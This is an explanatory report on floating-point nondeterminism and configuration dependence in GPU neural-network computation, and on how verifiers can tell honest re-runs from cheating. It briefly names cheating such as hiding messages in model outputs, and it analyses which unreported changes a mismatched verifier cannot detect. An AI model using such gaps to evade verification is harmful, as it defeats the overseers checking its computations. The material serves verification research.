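# How much honest re-runs of neural network computations differ across GPUs, kernels and library versions

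## Why two honest executions give different numbers

A neural network computes by multiplying and adding large arrays of numbers (tensors), mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs). The people who rely on the results usually did not see the computation happen. A company may need to prove that it trained a model it claims to own. A customer may want evidence that a service ran the model named in the contract, and governments that agree to restrain AI development would want to check each other's data centres. One way to check a computation is to rerun part of it.

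The prover reports a result, and the verifier repeats the computation to check it. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini et al., 2021) applies this scheme to training. The prover saves checkpoints, which are copies of the network's weights, at intervals during training and records which data it used between them. The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the training steps that followed and compares the result with the next checkpoint. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes the equivalent for inference, which is the running of a trained network. The prover states that input x gave output y, and the verifier later reruns some of these computations.

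Two parties who run the same weights on the same input with correct software often get results that differ in the last digits, so a verifier cannot simply check whether the results are equal. An honest discrepancy is the numerical difference between two correct executions of the same specified computation. It depends on the configuration, which is the full combination of GPU model, software versions, number format, batch size and everything else that affects the arithmetic. The honest spread is the distribution of honest discrepancies over the configurations and inputs that the verifier will accept.

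A verifier who underestimates the honest spread will accuse honest provers, and one who overestimates it can miss cheating. Cankaya lists some cheating that could go unnoticed this way, such as hiding messages in a model's outputs, changing the software without reporting it, and running extra computation in unreported parts of a batch. Some systems avoid the problem by prescribing the configuration. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) fixes the GPU architecture, driver and library versions for both sides, so the verifier only has to check whether two byte strings are equal. A verifier without access to the prover's hardware or software cannot do this, and has to estimate the honest spread from its own trusted executions, called reference replicas. Which replicas are worth running depends on where the differences come from.

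### Rounding and the order of addition

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a significand with a set number of digits. BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI, has eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can therefore represent only the even whole numbers. Suppose a program adds 256, 1 and 1 and rounds to BF16 after every step:

- (256 + 1) + 1: the exact value 257 lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual tie rule rounds it to 256. The second 1 disappears in the same way, and the result is 256.
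- 256 + (1 + 1): the bracket gives 2, and 256 + 2 is exactly 258.

Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, so moving the brackets can change the sum. Here 258 is the more accurate answer, but a program that returns 256 has followed the rules of the format at every step.

Real programs seldom add in BF16. A kernel is a program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) notes that kernels commonly accumulate intermediate results in FP32 and that a BF16 pipeline then rounds the total to BF16 for storage. FP32 is a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits, so the example above fails only from 16,777,216 upwards.

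The final rounding erases most of the small remaining differences but occasionally enlarges one. For example, if one kernel computes 257 and another computes the next larger FP32 number, about 257.00003, rounding to BF16 turns the first into 256 and the second into 258. The difference grows from about 0.00003 to 2, and the next layer takes the rounded values as its input.

A reduction is an operation that combines many numbers into one, and the order in which a kernel adds up the terms is its reduction order. *LLM-42* (2026), which describes a system for deterministic inference with language models, lists reductions in most parts of such a model: matrix multiplication, attention (the step in which each token draws on earlier ones), normalisation and the communication between GPUs. Programmers have some freedom to choose the order in each of these, and the designers of fast kernels use that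 freedom.

### Where the arithmetic changes

Some of the order in which numbers are added is built into the chip. NVIDIA's GPUs contain tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of matrices and add several products at once. A tensor core shifts all terms to the scale of the largest, cuts off digits beyond a set width and adds what is left, whereas the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic would require rounding after each addition. Manufacturers seldom document the details, but Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) reconstructed them in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* using specially designed inputs. For 16-bit inputs and FP32 output, the V100 adds four products at a time and keeps 23 binary places, the A100 adds eight and keeps 24, and the H100 and B200 add sixteen and keep 25.

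The exact sum of 1 and four terms of 2⁻²⁵ each is 1 + 2⁻²³, which FP32 can hold. According to Khattak and Mikaitis's models, an A100 keeps 24 binary places, so it loses each of the four small terms and returns 1. An H100 keeps 25 places and returns 1 + 2⁻²³.

A GPU's model name does not reliably indicate how it does this arithmetic. The A100, A30 and L40S handle 16-bit inputs the same way, but a single H100 can handle 8-bit inputs in two ways, depending on the instruction. One instruction uses a native 8-bit circuit that keeps 13 binary places, and another first converts the inputs to 16 bits. AMD changed the method between generations. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) models one generation with a correctly rounded sum, its successor with pairwise addition, and a third, for 16-bit inputs, with a shift to a common scale.

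The ordinary arithmetic units of an NVIDIA GPU follow the floating-point standard and return the same bits on every architecture, as Cooper, Jeong and colleagues point out in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). They also warn that a matrix multiplication listed as FP32 often runs on tensor cores in TF32, a shorter format that first rounds the inputs to a 10-bit significand.

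Above the level of the single instruction, software sets the order in which terms are added. A matrix multiplication kernel cuts the output matrix into tiles and assigns each tile to one of the GPU's processors (an H100 has 132). Each number in a tile is a sum of K products, where K is the dimension the two input matrices share, and the processor computes this sum one block of K at a time. Different tile and block sizes group the terms differently.

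A small matrix may divide into too few tiles to occupy the GPU. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by Horace He at the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of a 1,024 by 1,024 output divided into 128 by 128 tiles, which makes only 64. The usual remedy is split-K, in which two processors share a tile. Each number in the tile is a sum of K products. One processor sums the first half of the products, the other sums the second half, and a last addition combines the results. This regroups the additions, as when (256 + 1) + 1 becomes 256 + (1 + 1).

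A rule inside a library usually determines which kernel runs and with how many splits. NVIDIA's cuBLAS, the standard library for matrix multiplication on its GPUs, holds many kernels for the same task and selects one by matrix shape, number format and GPU. A new version can add kernels or change the rule, so NVIDIA does not guarantee the same bits across toolkit versions. The cuBLAS documentation, which a user quotes in the forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, guarantees the same bits at every run only within one toolkit version, on GPUs with the same architecture and the same number of processors. For another interface, NVIDIA's documentation also excludes changes in the number of threads and in the leading dimension, the spacing of a matrix's rows or columns in memory.

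Some differences come from operations other than sums. Attention needs exponentials, and normalisation needs square roots. IEEE 754 does not fix the result of an exponential, and NVIDIA's GPUs compute exponentials and reciprocal square roots in special hardware with lookup tables that vary by architecture. Cankaya puts the error of this hardware at up to two units in the last place. The computed values of sines and cosines, which many models use to encode token positions, depend on the version of the maths library.

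The compiler, which translates source code into GPU instructions, can also change the result, since it may fuse a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. For example, if a = 1 + 2⁻⁷ in BF16, then computing a × a − (1 + 2⁻⁶) gives 0 when the product is rounded before the subtraction and 2⁻¹⁴ when only the final result is rounded.

Batch size can affect the result because it is one of the dimensions of the matrices. A server processes many users' requests together to keep the GPU busy, and the number of requests changes from moment to moment. *CoRun* (2026) illustrates the effect with a GPU of two processors. A batch of one row offers little parallel work, so the kernel splits the row's sum between the processors. A batch of four rows occupies both processors without a split, so the same row goes through a different reduction order. Standard matrix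 multiplication kernels lack batch invariance, the property that an input's result does not depend on how many other inputs the GPU processes with it. In a few kernels, such as those using the "stream-k" method that He describes, a row's position within the batch can also affect its result.

For language models, the number of rows also depends on the phase. During prefill, the model processes a known text in parallel, and the number of rows is the batch size times the length of the text. During decode, it generates one token at a time, and each request contributes a single row. To save time, a verifier can run the whole finished text through prefill at once, but the prover generated it in decode, with different matrix shapes and possibly different kernels, so their results can differ.

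The problem also arises in attention, because its sums run over all earlier tokens. In He's example, there are 80 earlier tokens in memory and 48 new ones, processed in blocks of 32. A kernel that handles the two groups separately uses three blocks for the earlier tokens and two for the new ones, five in all. A kernel that handles all 128 tokens together uses four.

Large models run on several GPUs, and some ways of dividing them add another sum. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a part of every layer's weight matrix. Zhang and colleagues distinguish two ways to cut the matrix. If each GPU computes different columns of the output, every output number still comes from one complete sum on one GPU, and the split is harmless. If the cut runs through the shared dimension K, each of the C GPUs obtains only a partial result, and the full product is

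XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ + … + X_C W_C.

The GPUs combine these parts in a communication step called the all-reduce. The value of C determines which terms each GPU adds before this step. For example, if one GPU adds the terms 256, 1, 1 and 1 from left to right in BF16, it gets 256. If two GPUs add two terms each and then combine their sums, the result is 258.

Pipeline parallelism places whole layers on different GPUs and passes only finished results between them, so it doesn't split any sum across GPUs. Data parallelism gives each GPU a full copy of the model and a share of the batch, which for inference is equivalent to changing the batch size.

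In the cases so far, a second run under identical conditions performs its operations in the same order as the first. With atomic addition, that order can change. Suppose 100 processors each hold one number and must add it to a common total. The hardware guarantees that every number is included, but the processors add their numbers in the order they finish, which varies with memory traffic, clock speed and temperature. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) describe the effect as a random permutation of the terms before an ordinary sum.

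Kernel designers can avoid atomic additions, whose order can vary between runs. To add 100 numbers, for instance, a kernel can sum five groups of 20 and then add the five totals in a set order. Horace He reports that the forward pass of a language model, the computation from input to output, typically contains no atomic additions. Cankaya found an exception in certain kernels for integer-compressed weights. Training is more exposed to this variation because some widely used attention and normalisation kernels still use atomic additions in the backward pass, which computes how each weight should change.

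Autotuning can also make results change between runs. The software times several candidate kernels at run time and keeps the fastest. When two are almost equally fast, timing noise can change which one is chosen from one run to the next, so results can differ even if each kernel is perfectly repeatable. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) follows earlier work in treating autotuning as the root cause of deviations between repeated training runs, and adds that other processes on the machine may influence the choice. Timings also differ between GPUs, so autotuning makes results depend on the hardware even when all candidates are available on both machines.

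### Run-to-run nondeterminism and configuration dependence

Run-to-run nondeterminism means that repeated runs in the same configuration give different results. Atomic additions and autotuning can cause it. Configuration dependence means that results repeat exactly within a configuration but differ between configurations. Differences in tensor-core design, tile size, library version, batch size and tensor parallelism cause it.

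NVIDIA's CUB library of basic parallel operations reflects this distinction by letting programmers choose among three levels of reproducibility for a sum. The weakest allows atomic additions and does not guarantee that the last digits will match between runs. The default uses a fixed tree of additions and returns the same bits on every run on one GPU. The strictest returns the same bits on different GPUs, because it groups the terms by magnitude and adds them in a way that does not depend on the architecture. NVIDIA states that this can make large sums take 20 to 30% longer, which helps explain why providers do not eliminate all differences.

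Variation between runs and variation between configurations have to be sampled differently. If a computation uses atomic additions, its results change from run to run, and a verifier can measure the variation by repeating the run. If it uses autotuning, each repetition has to start afresh so that the kernels are timed again. If it uses neither, repeating a run on the same input and configuration gives the same numbers and no information about other configurations. The verifier then has to vary the configuration, with only one run per input for each. Three GPU models, two library versions, four tensor-parallel sizes and eight batch sizes make 192 configurations.

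What counts as random also depends on what the prover records. A user who sends the same question twice to a busy server may get two different answers even if every kernel is deterministic, because the batch size changes with the load. This looks like run-to-run nondeterminism to the user, but a verifier with a log of the batch sizes can reproduce both answers and treat the difference as configuration dependence. Cankaya notes that such a log takes one integer per forward pass. Without it, the verifier has to include the variation across a range of batch sizes in the honest spread.

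### Three measures of the difference

Relative L2 distance compares two tensors of any kind. It is the Euclidean length of their difference divided by the length of the reference tensor:

‖y − y_ref‖ / ‖y_ref‖.

If the reference is (3, 4) and a second result is (3.03, 4.04), the difference has length 0.05 and the reference has length 5, so the relative L2 distance is 0.01, or 1%. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses this measure on recomputed weights and on activations, the intermediate values inside a network.

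Relative L2 distance doesn't show how the difference is distributed across elements. If a reference has 10,000 elements, all equal to 1, an error of 1 in one element and an error of 0.01 in every element both give a relative L2 distance of 1%. Shanmugavelu and colleagues also measure the share of elements that differ at all, which is 0.01% in the first case and 100% in the second.

Reproduction error is the distance between a recorded training checkpoint and the verifier's recomputation of it. The verifier starts from the recorded weights θᵢ, trains on the recorded data and obtains θ′ᵢ₊₁, its own version of the next recorded weights θᵢ₊₁. Suliman and colleagues write the error as ‖θᵢ₊₁ − θ′ᵢ₊₁‖ and report the largest value over repeated recomputations. For example, if training moves a network's two weights from (0.48, −0.18) to (0.51, −0.22) and the verifier gets (0.51003, −0.22004), the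 reproduction error is 0.00005.

Whether that difference is small depends on what it is divided by. Relative to the length of the weights, it is about 0.00009. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking training runs, instead divides it by the length of the verifier's own update, here about 0.05, which gives 0.001. This has the practical advantage that a prover who skips the training and returns the starting weights scores exactly 1, however small the training step should have been. If the difference is divided by the length of the weights, the same fraud scores lower as the learning rate falls.

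Token disagreement between two executions of a language model is the share of positions at which they select different tokens. The model assigns a score to every possible next token, and greedy decoding selects the token with the highest score. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so if two tokens score 12.5 and 12.4375 in one execution, a difference of one rounding step in each score can reverse their order in another. Four such reversals in 1,000 positions give a token disagreement of 0.4%. Discrepancies too small to change the selected token are not counted, so token disagreement can be zero even when the relative L2 distance between the scores is not.

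Token disagreement has a clear meaning only if both executions receive the same preceding text. If two executions generate freely and select different tokens at the 40th position, their inputs differ from the 41st position on, and they are no longer performing the same computation. With teacher forcing, the experimenter feeds every execution the same fixed tokens and records which token each would have selected, so a disagreement at one position cannot cause another at the next.

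## Inference experiments that change one setting at a time

The most direct way to measure a setting's effect is to run the same network on the same input twice, changing only that setting between runs, and compare the outputs. This works best when runs with identical settings agree exactly. Otherwise, part of the difference may be run-to-run nondeterminism, and the experimenter has to repeat every run many times to separate it from the setting's effect. An early large study of inference had this problem on GPUs because of autotuning.

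### Autotuned convolutions

Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, compared image classifiers on 75 platforms, 64 using ordinary processors (CPUs) and 11 using GPUs. The classifiers were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture. All platforms used the same packaged software, including version 2.5.0 of the machine-learning framework TensorFlow. The researchers sorted the platforms into equivalence classes, where two platforms share a class if they return the same bits in the network's last layer. They found up to 26 classes, whereas exact arithmetic would produce only one.

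The CPUs fell into 3 to 16 classes, depending on the network, and each CPU returned the same bits on every repetition. The classes largely matched differences in the number of cores and the width of the vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. Both affect the order of addition. The 11 GPU platforms fell into 8 to 10 classes. Schlögl and colleagues tested each GPU platform with three networks and three pictures per network, and the output changed between repetitions in 39 of these 99 cases.

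The cause was the choice of convolution algorithm. A library can compute a convolution with a direct loop, a matrix multiplication, a Fourier transform, or Winograd's method, which transforms the picture and the filter to save multiplications. These algorithms would agree in exact arithmetic, but they round differently. Before the first inference, TensorFlow timed each available algorithm once for each layer and kept the fastest. On a P100 GPU, 33 fresh starts with the same network and picture produced six different sequences of algorithms and four different outputs.

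Changing the algorithm did not always change the results. A GTX 1650 and an RTX 2070 used the same algorithms for the first 15 convolutions of one network. For the 16th, they used different versions of matrix multiplication, which differ only in what they store in memory, and the results still agreed. In the last three convolutions, the GTX 1650 switched to Winograd's method while the RTX 2070 did not, and the results differed from there on. Once Schlögl and colleagues controlled for influences of this kind, all outputs repeated exactly, so they ruled out race conditions such as atomic additions that finish in a varying order.

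The study's comparison of GPUs shows little about the effect of the hardware itself, because changing the GPU may also change which algorithm runs. Moving the same GPU to a different machine could also change the algorithm. The study used the same software on every machine, so it could not measure the effect of the library version.

Language models consist mainly of matrix multiplications. cuBLAS usually selects the kernel for these by a fixed rule rather than by timing, so experiments can be much cleaner.

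### A baseline of zero

Cankaya rented NVIDIA GPUs from two cloud providers and ran language models in two widely used programs, vLLM (an engine for serving many users at once) and Hugging Face Transformers (a general library). Cankaya modified neither program and left their determinism options off, so the results apply to software as providers commonly run it. Most prompts were natural-language texts of about 10,000 tokens. Cankaya used teacher forcing for comparisons during decode.

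Cankaya measured differences as L2 distances, divided by the length of a reference vector only when the result is a percentage. In Transformers, the comparisons covered log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens), the key vectors that attention stores for earlier tokens, and sometimes the hidden states passed between layers. vLLM's public interface gives access only to log-probabilities.

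The distance between repeated runs was exactly zero, in both prefill and decode, when the GPU model, software stack, number format, kernels, batch size and tensor-parallel size stayed the same. The only exceptions were some integer formats. Cankaya tested models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families in formats from BF16 down to 4-bit integers. The deterministic cases included mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, running under tensor parallelism on texts of about 120,000 tokens.

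The individual card made no difference either. An A100 from one provider and an A100 from the other returned identical results, although the two cards used different connectors (PCIe and SXM). Manufacturers disable defective processors on their chips, but they leave the same number enabled on every card of a given product, so this doesn't change the arithmetic. To repeat a run exactly, a verifier therefore needs the same GPU model as the prover, and any card of that model should do.

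Cankaya traced the exceptions with a test that changed one setting. GPTQ and AWQ are methods of compressing a model's weights to integers of a few bits. Qwen3-8B gave repeatable results with AWQ, and also with GPTQ as long as vLLM used a kernel called Marlin. When Cankaya switched Marlin off, vLLM fell back on an older kernel, exllama, and the log-probabilities changed from run to run. The source code of exllama contains atomic additions. Kimi-K2-Thinking, a large model with 4-bit weights, also gave varying results, which Cankaya attributed to its integer kernels.

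From this Cankaya concluded that inference in these two programs is deterministic unless a kernel uses atomic additions, which is now rare. A later result suggests that exceptions are not limited to integer formats. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B in BF16 on an H100 with a batch size of one. By default, the attention step used kernels from cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network operations, and repeated runs on the same prompt gave different logits (the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities). At the 280th generated token, one logit was 24.625 in one run and 24.5 in another, which are neighbouring numbers in BF16. After Qi and colleagues disabled the cuDNN attention kernels, all runs agreed bit for bit.

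They did not establish which operation inside the kernel caused the variation. It may have been an atomic addition, in which case Cankaya's rule still holds. But the variation came from a default setting in an uncompressed model, so a verifier can't assume that avoiding integer weights makes a configuration deterministic. The verifier needs to check each attention kernel separately, which takes a few repeated runs.

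### GPU models and library versions

With a baseline of zero, any distance that appears after a change is due to that change. Cankaya ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on seven NVIDIA products, ten times on each, using a prompt of 1,134 tokens in FP16, a 16-bit format with 11 significant binary digits. The ten runs on each product agreed exactly. The two versions of the A100 also agreed with each other, as did two versions of the H100 and the newer H200. That left four groups with different hidden states:

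| L2 distance | A100 | A40 | H100 and H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A40 | 0.496 | | |
| H100 and H200 | 0.526 | 0.549 | |
| L40S | 0.450 | 0.576 | 0.456 |

The A100 and the A40 both belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation, but their results differ almost as much as those of the A100 and the H100. Cankaya interprets the non-zero distances as boundaries between GPU architectures, which is too simple for this pair. A verifier therefore can't expect to match a prover's results just because both used Ampere GPUs.

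If Khattak and Mikaitis are right that the tensor cores of the A100 and the L40S treat 16-bit inputs alike, the distance of 0.450 between these two GPUs must come from something else, such as a different choice of kernel and tile size or the special circuits for exponentials. Changing only the GPU model can alter several parts of the computation at once, some of which are software.

The zeros may also not hold for other inputs. Cankaya found the same pattern at batch sizes of two and four, but NVIDIA's guarantee for cuBLAS does not cover GPUs with different numbers of processors. Two such GPUs that agree on a prompt of 1,134 tokens could still run different kernels for matrices of another shape.

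Changing the library version had either no effect or a large one. CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform for GPU computing, includes the cuBLAS library. Cankaya compared A100s under CUDA 12.8 and 12.9 and found identical hidden states and key vectors in all 29 layers sampled. The changelog for the newer cuBLAS lists no new kernels for the A100, so one would expect the library to keep using the old ones. Between CUDA 11.8 and 12.1, however, the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B differed by 1 to 5% in relative L2 distance, and the error accumulated across layers.

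Cankaya attributes this to version 12.0 of cuBLAS, which removed some options for matrix multiplication and added kernels for the newer Hopper GPUs, changing the rules for selecting kernels. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on the release notes, not on a trace of the kernels that ran. A version number is a poor guide to the size of the difference. The update from 12.8 to 12.9 could well change results on a GPU for which it did add kernels. Minor differences in firmware, the software built into the card, had no effect in Cankaya's tests.

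### Parallelism and batch size

As expected, pipeline parallelism did not change the outputs when Cankaya ran Mistral Small 3 on one, two and four A100s. Tensor parallelism did change them.

Cankaya measured the effect of batch size by keeping one request fixed, adding others to the batch, and comparing only the fixed request's results. Adding requests usually changed those results, but during prefill the differences shrank as prompts got longer. Differences between large batch sizes disappeared first, and batch size had no effect on prefill for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

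The shapes of the matrices explain this. Suppose a kernel uses tiles of 128 by 128 numbers and the output has 4,096 columns, or 32 tiles across. A single prompt of 250 tokens, with one matrix row per token, fills two rows of tiles, or 64 tiles. That is too few to occupy the 108 processors of an A100, so the library may use split-K. Two such prompts fill 128 tiles, which is enough without split-K, so the reduction order can change between batch sizes of one and two. A prompt of 4,000 tokens fills 1,024 tiles and keeps the GPU busy on its own, so adding prompts is unlikely to change which kernel the library uses.

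Decode processes one row per request, so the matrices stay small however long the text is. Cankaya found groups of neighbouring batch sizes that gave identical outputs in decode. For example, a request could return the same bits in a batch of four as in a batch of five. Tensor cores work on blocks of fixed dimensions, so a kernel may handle four and five rows in the same way. For a given text length, the groups were the same for all prompts. They became rarer as the text grew, probably because attention then sums over more stored tokens and may divide that sum differently.

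These results refine Cankaya's December 2025 post, *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature*. The post lists prefill results as independent of batch size without a condition on length, and a verifier who relied on that could wrongly accuse a provider who batches short prompts. It also lists the batch size in decode as detectable on identical hardware. The later paper shows that this is only partly true, because a verifier can't distinguish batch sizes that give the same bits.

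The content of the other requests in a batch did not matter in any of Cankaya's experiments. Qi and colleagues found the same when they gave every prompt a fixed amount of space. They kept the batch size fixed and exchanged the other requests, and the model generated the same text for the unchanged request in all runs. With ordinary batching, only 52.59% of the pairs of runs agreed, but the exchanged requests also had different lengths. Ordinary batching pads all prompts to the length of the longest, so a longer request changes the shape of the matrices for the whole batch.

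The two studies are therefore compatible, and together they show that a log of batch sizes is not always enough to repeat a run. Cankaya notes that if an engine mixes prefill and decode in one pass, the prover also has to record the phase and length of each request. Qi and colleagues' results suggest that request lengths also matter in padded prefill.

*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) measures the batch effect by comparing prompts run alone with the same prompts run in a batch of 50, on one GPU in BF16. The largest change in any logit averaged 0.28, and the highest-scoring token changed for 1.0% of the prompts.

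Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, varied the other requests in a request's batch over 50 runs at batch sizes of 2, 4, 8 and 16. They used four models on three NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 910, and measured how much each token's probability varied before the generated texts diverged. The variation grew with batch size and was almost the same on all four chips. It was also similar across Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

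Fu and colleagues found that the probabilities varied much more at some tokens than at others, even though the logits varied about equally. If only two tokens are possible and each has a probability of 50%, changing the gap between their logits by 0.1 changes each probability by about 2.5 percentage points. If one of them has a probability of 99%, the same change in the gap moves each probability by only about 0.1 points. A verifier who compares probabilities will therefore see small discrepancies wherever one token has a probability near 100%, even if the logits differ as much there as elsewhere.

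Fu and colleagues compared runs on the same chip. They found that a change of neighbours has a similar effect on all four chips, but they did not measure how much results differ between chips, such as an A100 and an H200.

### How far the ranking holds

Cankaya ranks the factors by the size of their effect. Number format and quantization (compressing weights to fewer bits) have the largest effect, followed by the attention implementation, the GPU model, and finally a group containing batch size, tensor parallelism and the difference between prefill and decode. Cankaya calls this order rough and adds that the effects of separate factors are approximately additive.

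The best evidence for the ranking comes from tests in which the verifier's GPU differs from the prover's. Cankaya generated outputs on one GPU model, replayed them on another with one further setting changed, and divided the resulting distance by the distance that the change of GPU causes alone. A ratio well above 1 means that the verifier can detect the further change, and a ratio near 1 means that the GPU difference hides it. All the tests in this table used an A100 and an H100:

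| Setting changed in addition to the GPU | Program and model | Ratio in prefill | Ratio in decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ or GPTQ, both with 4-bit weights | vLLM, Qwen3-8B | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Attention implementation | Transformers, Qwen2.5-7B | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size, nine values from 1 to 17 | Transformers, Qwen2.5-7B | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Marlin kernel on or off | vLLM, Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 0.95 |
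| Tensor parallelism over 1, 2 or 4 GPUs | vLLM, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | not given |

The upper part of the ranking is well supported. Changing the quantization method or the attention implementation has a much larger effect than changing the GPU. Quantization ranks first because AWQ and GPTQ round the weights differently, so the two runs in effect use slightly different models. The kernels that process the weights don't explain the high rank, since switching the Marlin kernel changes only how the GPU processes one set of GPTQ weights, and its effect is too small to see across GPUs. A verifier will normally require the prover to state the exact weights, which removes the rounding difference from the honest spread.

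The attention implementations are closer to a true honest discrepancy, since they all evaluate the same formula. Cankaya compared three: "eager", which computes the attention scores step by step; SDPA, PyTorch's built-in function; and FlashAttention-2, which works through the text in blocks and rescales its running totals. They would agree in exact arithmetic but differ in where and how often they round, although Cankaya attributes their large effect to qualitatively different mathematics. The ratio of 10.5 is an average over the mismatches, so it does not show whether all three are far apart or one is an outlier. A verifier who accepts several attention implementations would need to know this, because a single outlier could account for most of the honest spread.

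The ranking omits the library version, even though the change from CUDA 11.8 to 12.1 caused a relative error of 1 to 5%. We can't tell whether this effect is larger than that of the GPU model, because the distances between GPU models are absolute and Cankaya measured them with a different prompt. The ranking also omits the inference engine, because Cankaya did not compare vLLM with Transformers or other engines.

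In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) built 30 systems from four engines, six attention implementations and three GPU models (H100, A100 and L4). They trained a classifier to identify these three components from a system's answers alone. With greedy decoding, it identified all three without error. It needed about 10 prompts to identify the engine reliably, and close to 100 for the attention implementation and the GPU model.

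In one of their examples, the probability of the answer "Yes" was 0.4999 with the engine SGLang and 0.5622 with TensorRT-LLM, both on an H100 with the same attention implementation. The two answers to the question, "Yes" and "No", were almost tied, and the difference between their logits changed by 0.25.

These results suggest that the engine ranks near the top, but they don't support a large gap between attention and GPU model. The comparison is indirect because Wimbauer and colleagues measured how easily a classifier recognises a component. A small difference that always reverses the same few answers can be easier to recognise than a large one that reverses none. The classifier also had to choose among six attention implementations but only three GPU models.

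An engine can also change more than the rounding. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on a set of mathematics problems under six engines, all on L40 GPUs. Five engines scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and the sixth, Ollama, scored 73.3%. The differences were similar on H100s. The order of addition is unlikely to explain a gap of ten points, which suggests that Ollama ran the model with different settings or weights. If a verifier accepted such an engine, the spread among honest re-runs could become too wide to be useful.

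### Why a change of GPU hides smaller changes

The lower part of the ranking is harder to test because all its ratios in the table are close to 1. The batch-size test used prompts of 10,000 tokens, a length at which Cankaya found no effect of batch size in prefill, so the prefill ratio should have been 1, but it was 1.08. For tensor parallelism it was 0.90, which would mean that a second mismatch brought the results closer together. Deviations of about 10% therefore seem to arise by chance or from the choice of samples.

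Even a fairly large effect could hide within that scatter. A model's output contains thousands of numbers, and the rounding differences due to two separate causes usually point in unrelated directions. Their lengths then combine like the sides of a right triangle. If the change of GPU produces a distance of 10 and the change of batch size alone would produce 3, the two together produce

√(10² + 3²) ≈ 10.4.

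The ratio is 1.04, which the verifier can't distinguish from 1. By the same formula, an effect 46% as large as the GPU's would raise the ratio only to 1.10. In this sense, the contributions can be additive even when the smaller one barely changes the ratio.

The effects may also not add in this way. Suppose that any change in the order of addition, whatever its cause, replaces most of the rounding errors in a deep network with new, unrelated ones of the same typical size. Two executions would then be about equally far apart whether they differed in batch size, GPU model or both. The ratio would be about 1 even if changing batch size alone had as large an effect as changing the GPU model alone.

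The distances between GPU models fit this second account quite well. They all lie between 0.45 and 0.58, including the distance between the A100 and the L40S, whose tensor cores appear to work alike. Cankaya's support for additivity comes mainly from building a software emulator of GPU arithmetic, in which each corrected mismatch reduced the remaining error. That is evidence that errors can build up in stages, but it does not show how the effect of batch size compares with that of the GPU model. Settling the order would require changing the batch size on one GPU in decode, changing the GPU at a fixed batch size, and comparing the two distances for the same prompts. Until then, the ranking of batch size and tensor parallelism below the GPU model is less certain than the ranking of attention above it.

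For a verifier, the masking has the same effect under both accounts. If the verifier uses the prover's GPU model and software, honest repetitions are bit-identical, so it can detect any unreported change in tensor parallelism or decode batch size that alters even one bit. If it uses a different GPU model, it can still detect a change of attention implementation or weights, but not a change that affects only the order of addition.

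A verifier with the right GPU may still be unable to detect a wrong batch size if it replays the text in a different phase. Cankaya generated text in decode at various batch sizes on an A100 and recomputed it through prefill, also on an A100. The ratio was 0.98, so the verifier could not tell a wrong batch size from the right one.

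## Experiments that compare freely generated text

Cankaya's decode experiments gave every execution the same fixed tokens. Many other studies let each execution generate its own text and then compare the texts. This method needs no access to the model's internal numbers, and it captures differences that a user would notice. However, a tiny numerical discrepancy can change the text completely, and a larger one can leave it unchanged.

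### How one token changes the rest of a text

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) shows the point at which two greedy runs on the same question split. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it was about 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. For comparison, neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart.

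Suppose the text so far ends in "I", and one configuration computes a logit of 20.125 for "know" and 20 for "have". Another configuration computes a logit one rounding step lower for "know", at 20, and one step higher for "have", at 20.125. The difference between the logits has shifted by 0.25, which is more than the original lead of 0.125, so greedy decoding selects "have" instead of "know". If both logits had risen by one step, the difference would not have changed, and greedy decoding would still have selected "know".

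Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state the general condition. Let z be the logits in one execution, ẑ those in the other, and w the token that wins in the first. Exact ties aside, the second execution selects a different token if and only if some token v satisfies

[ẑ(v) − z(v)] − [ẑ(w) − z(w)] > z(w) − z(v).

The left side is the amount by which v gains on w, and the right side is w's original lead.

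Each run then adds its own token to the text and uses the longer text as its next input, so one continues from "I know" and the other from "I have". Because these inputs differ, the next logits usually differ by far more than any rounding error. One run may write "I know that the sum is even" and the other "I have to find the sum first", and in a long solution the two can end up using different methods.

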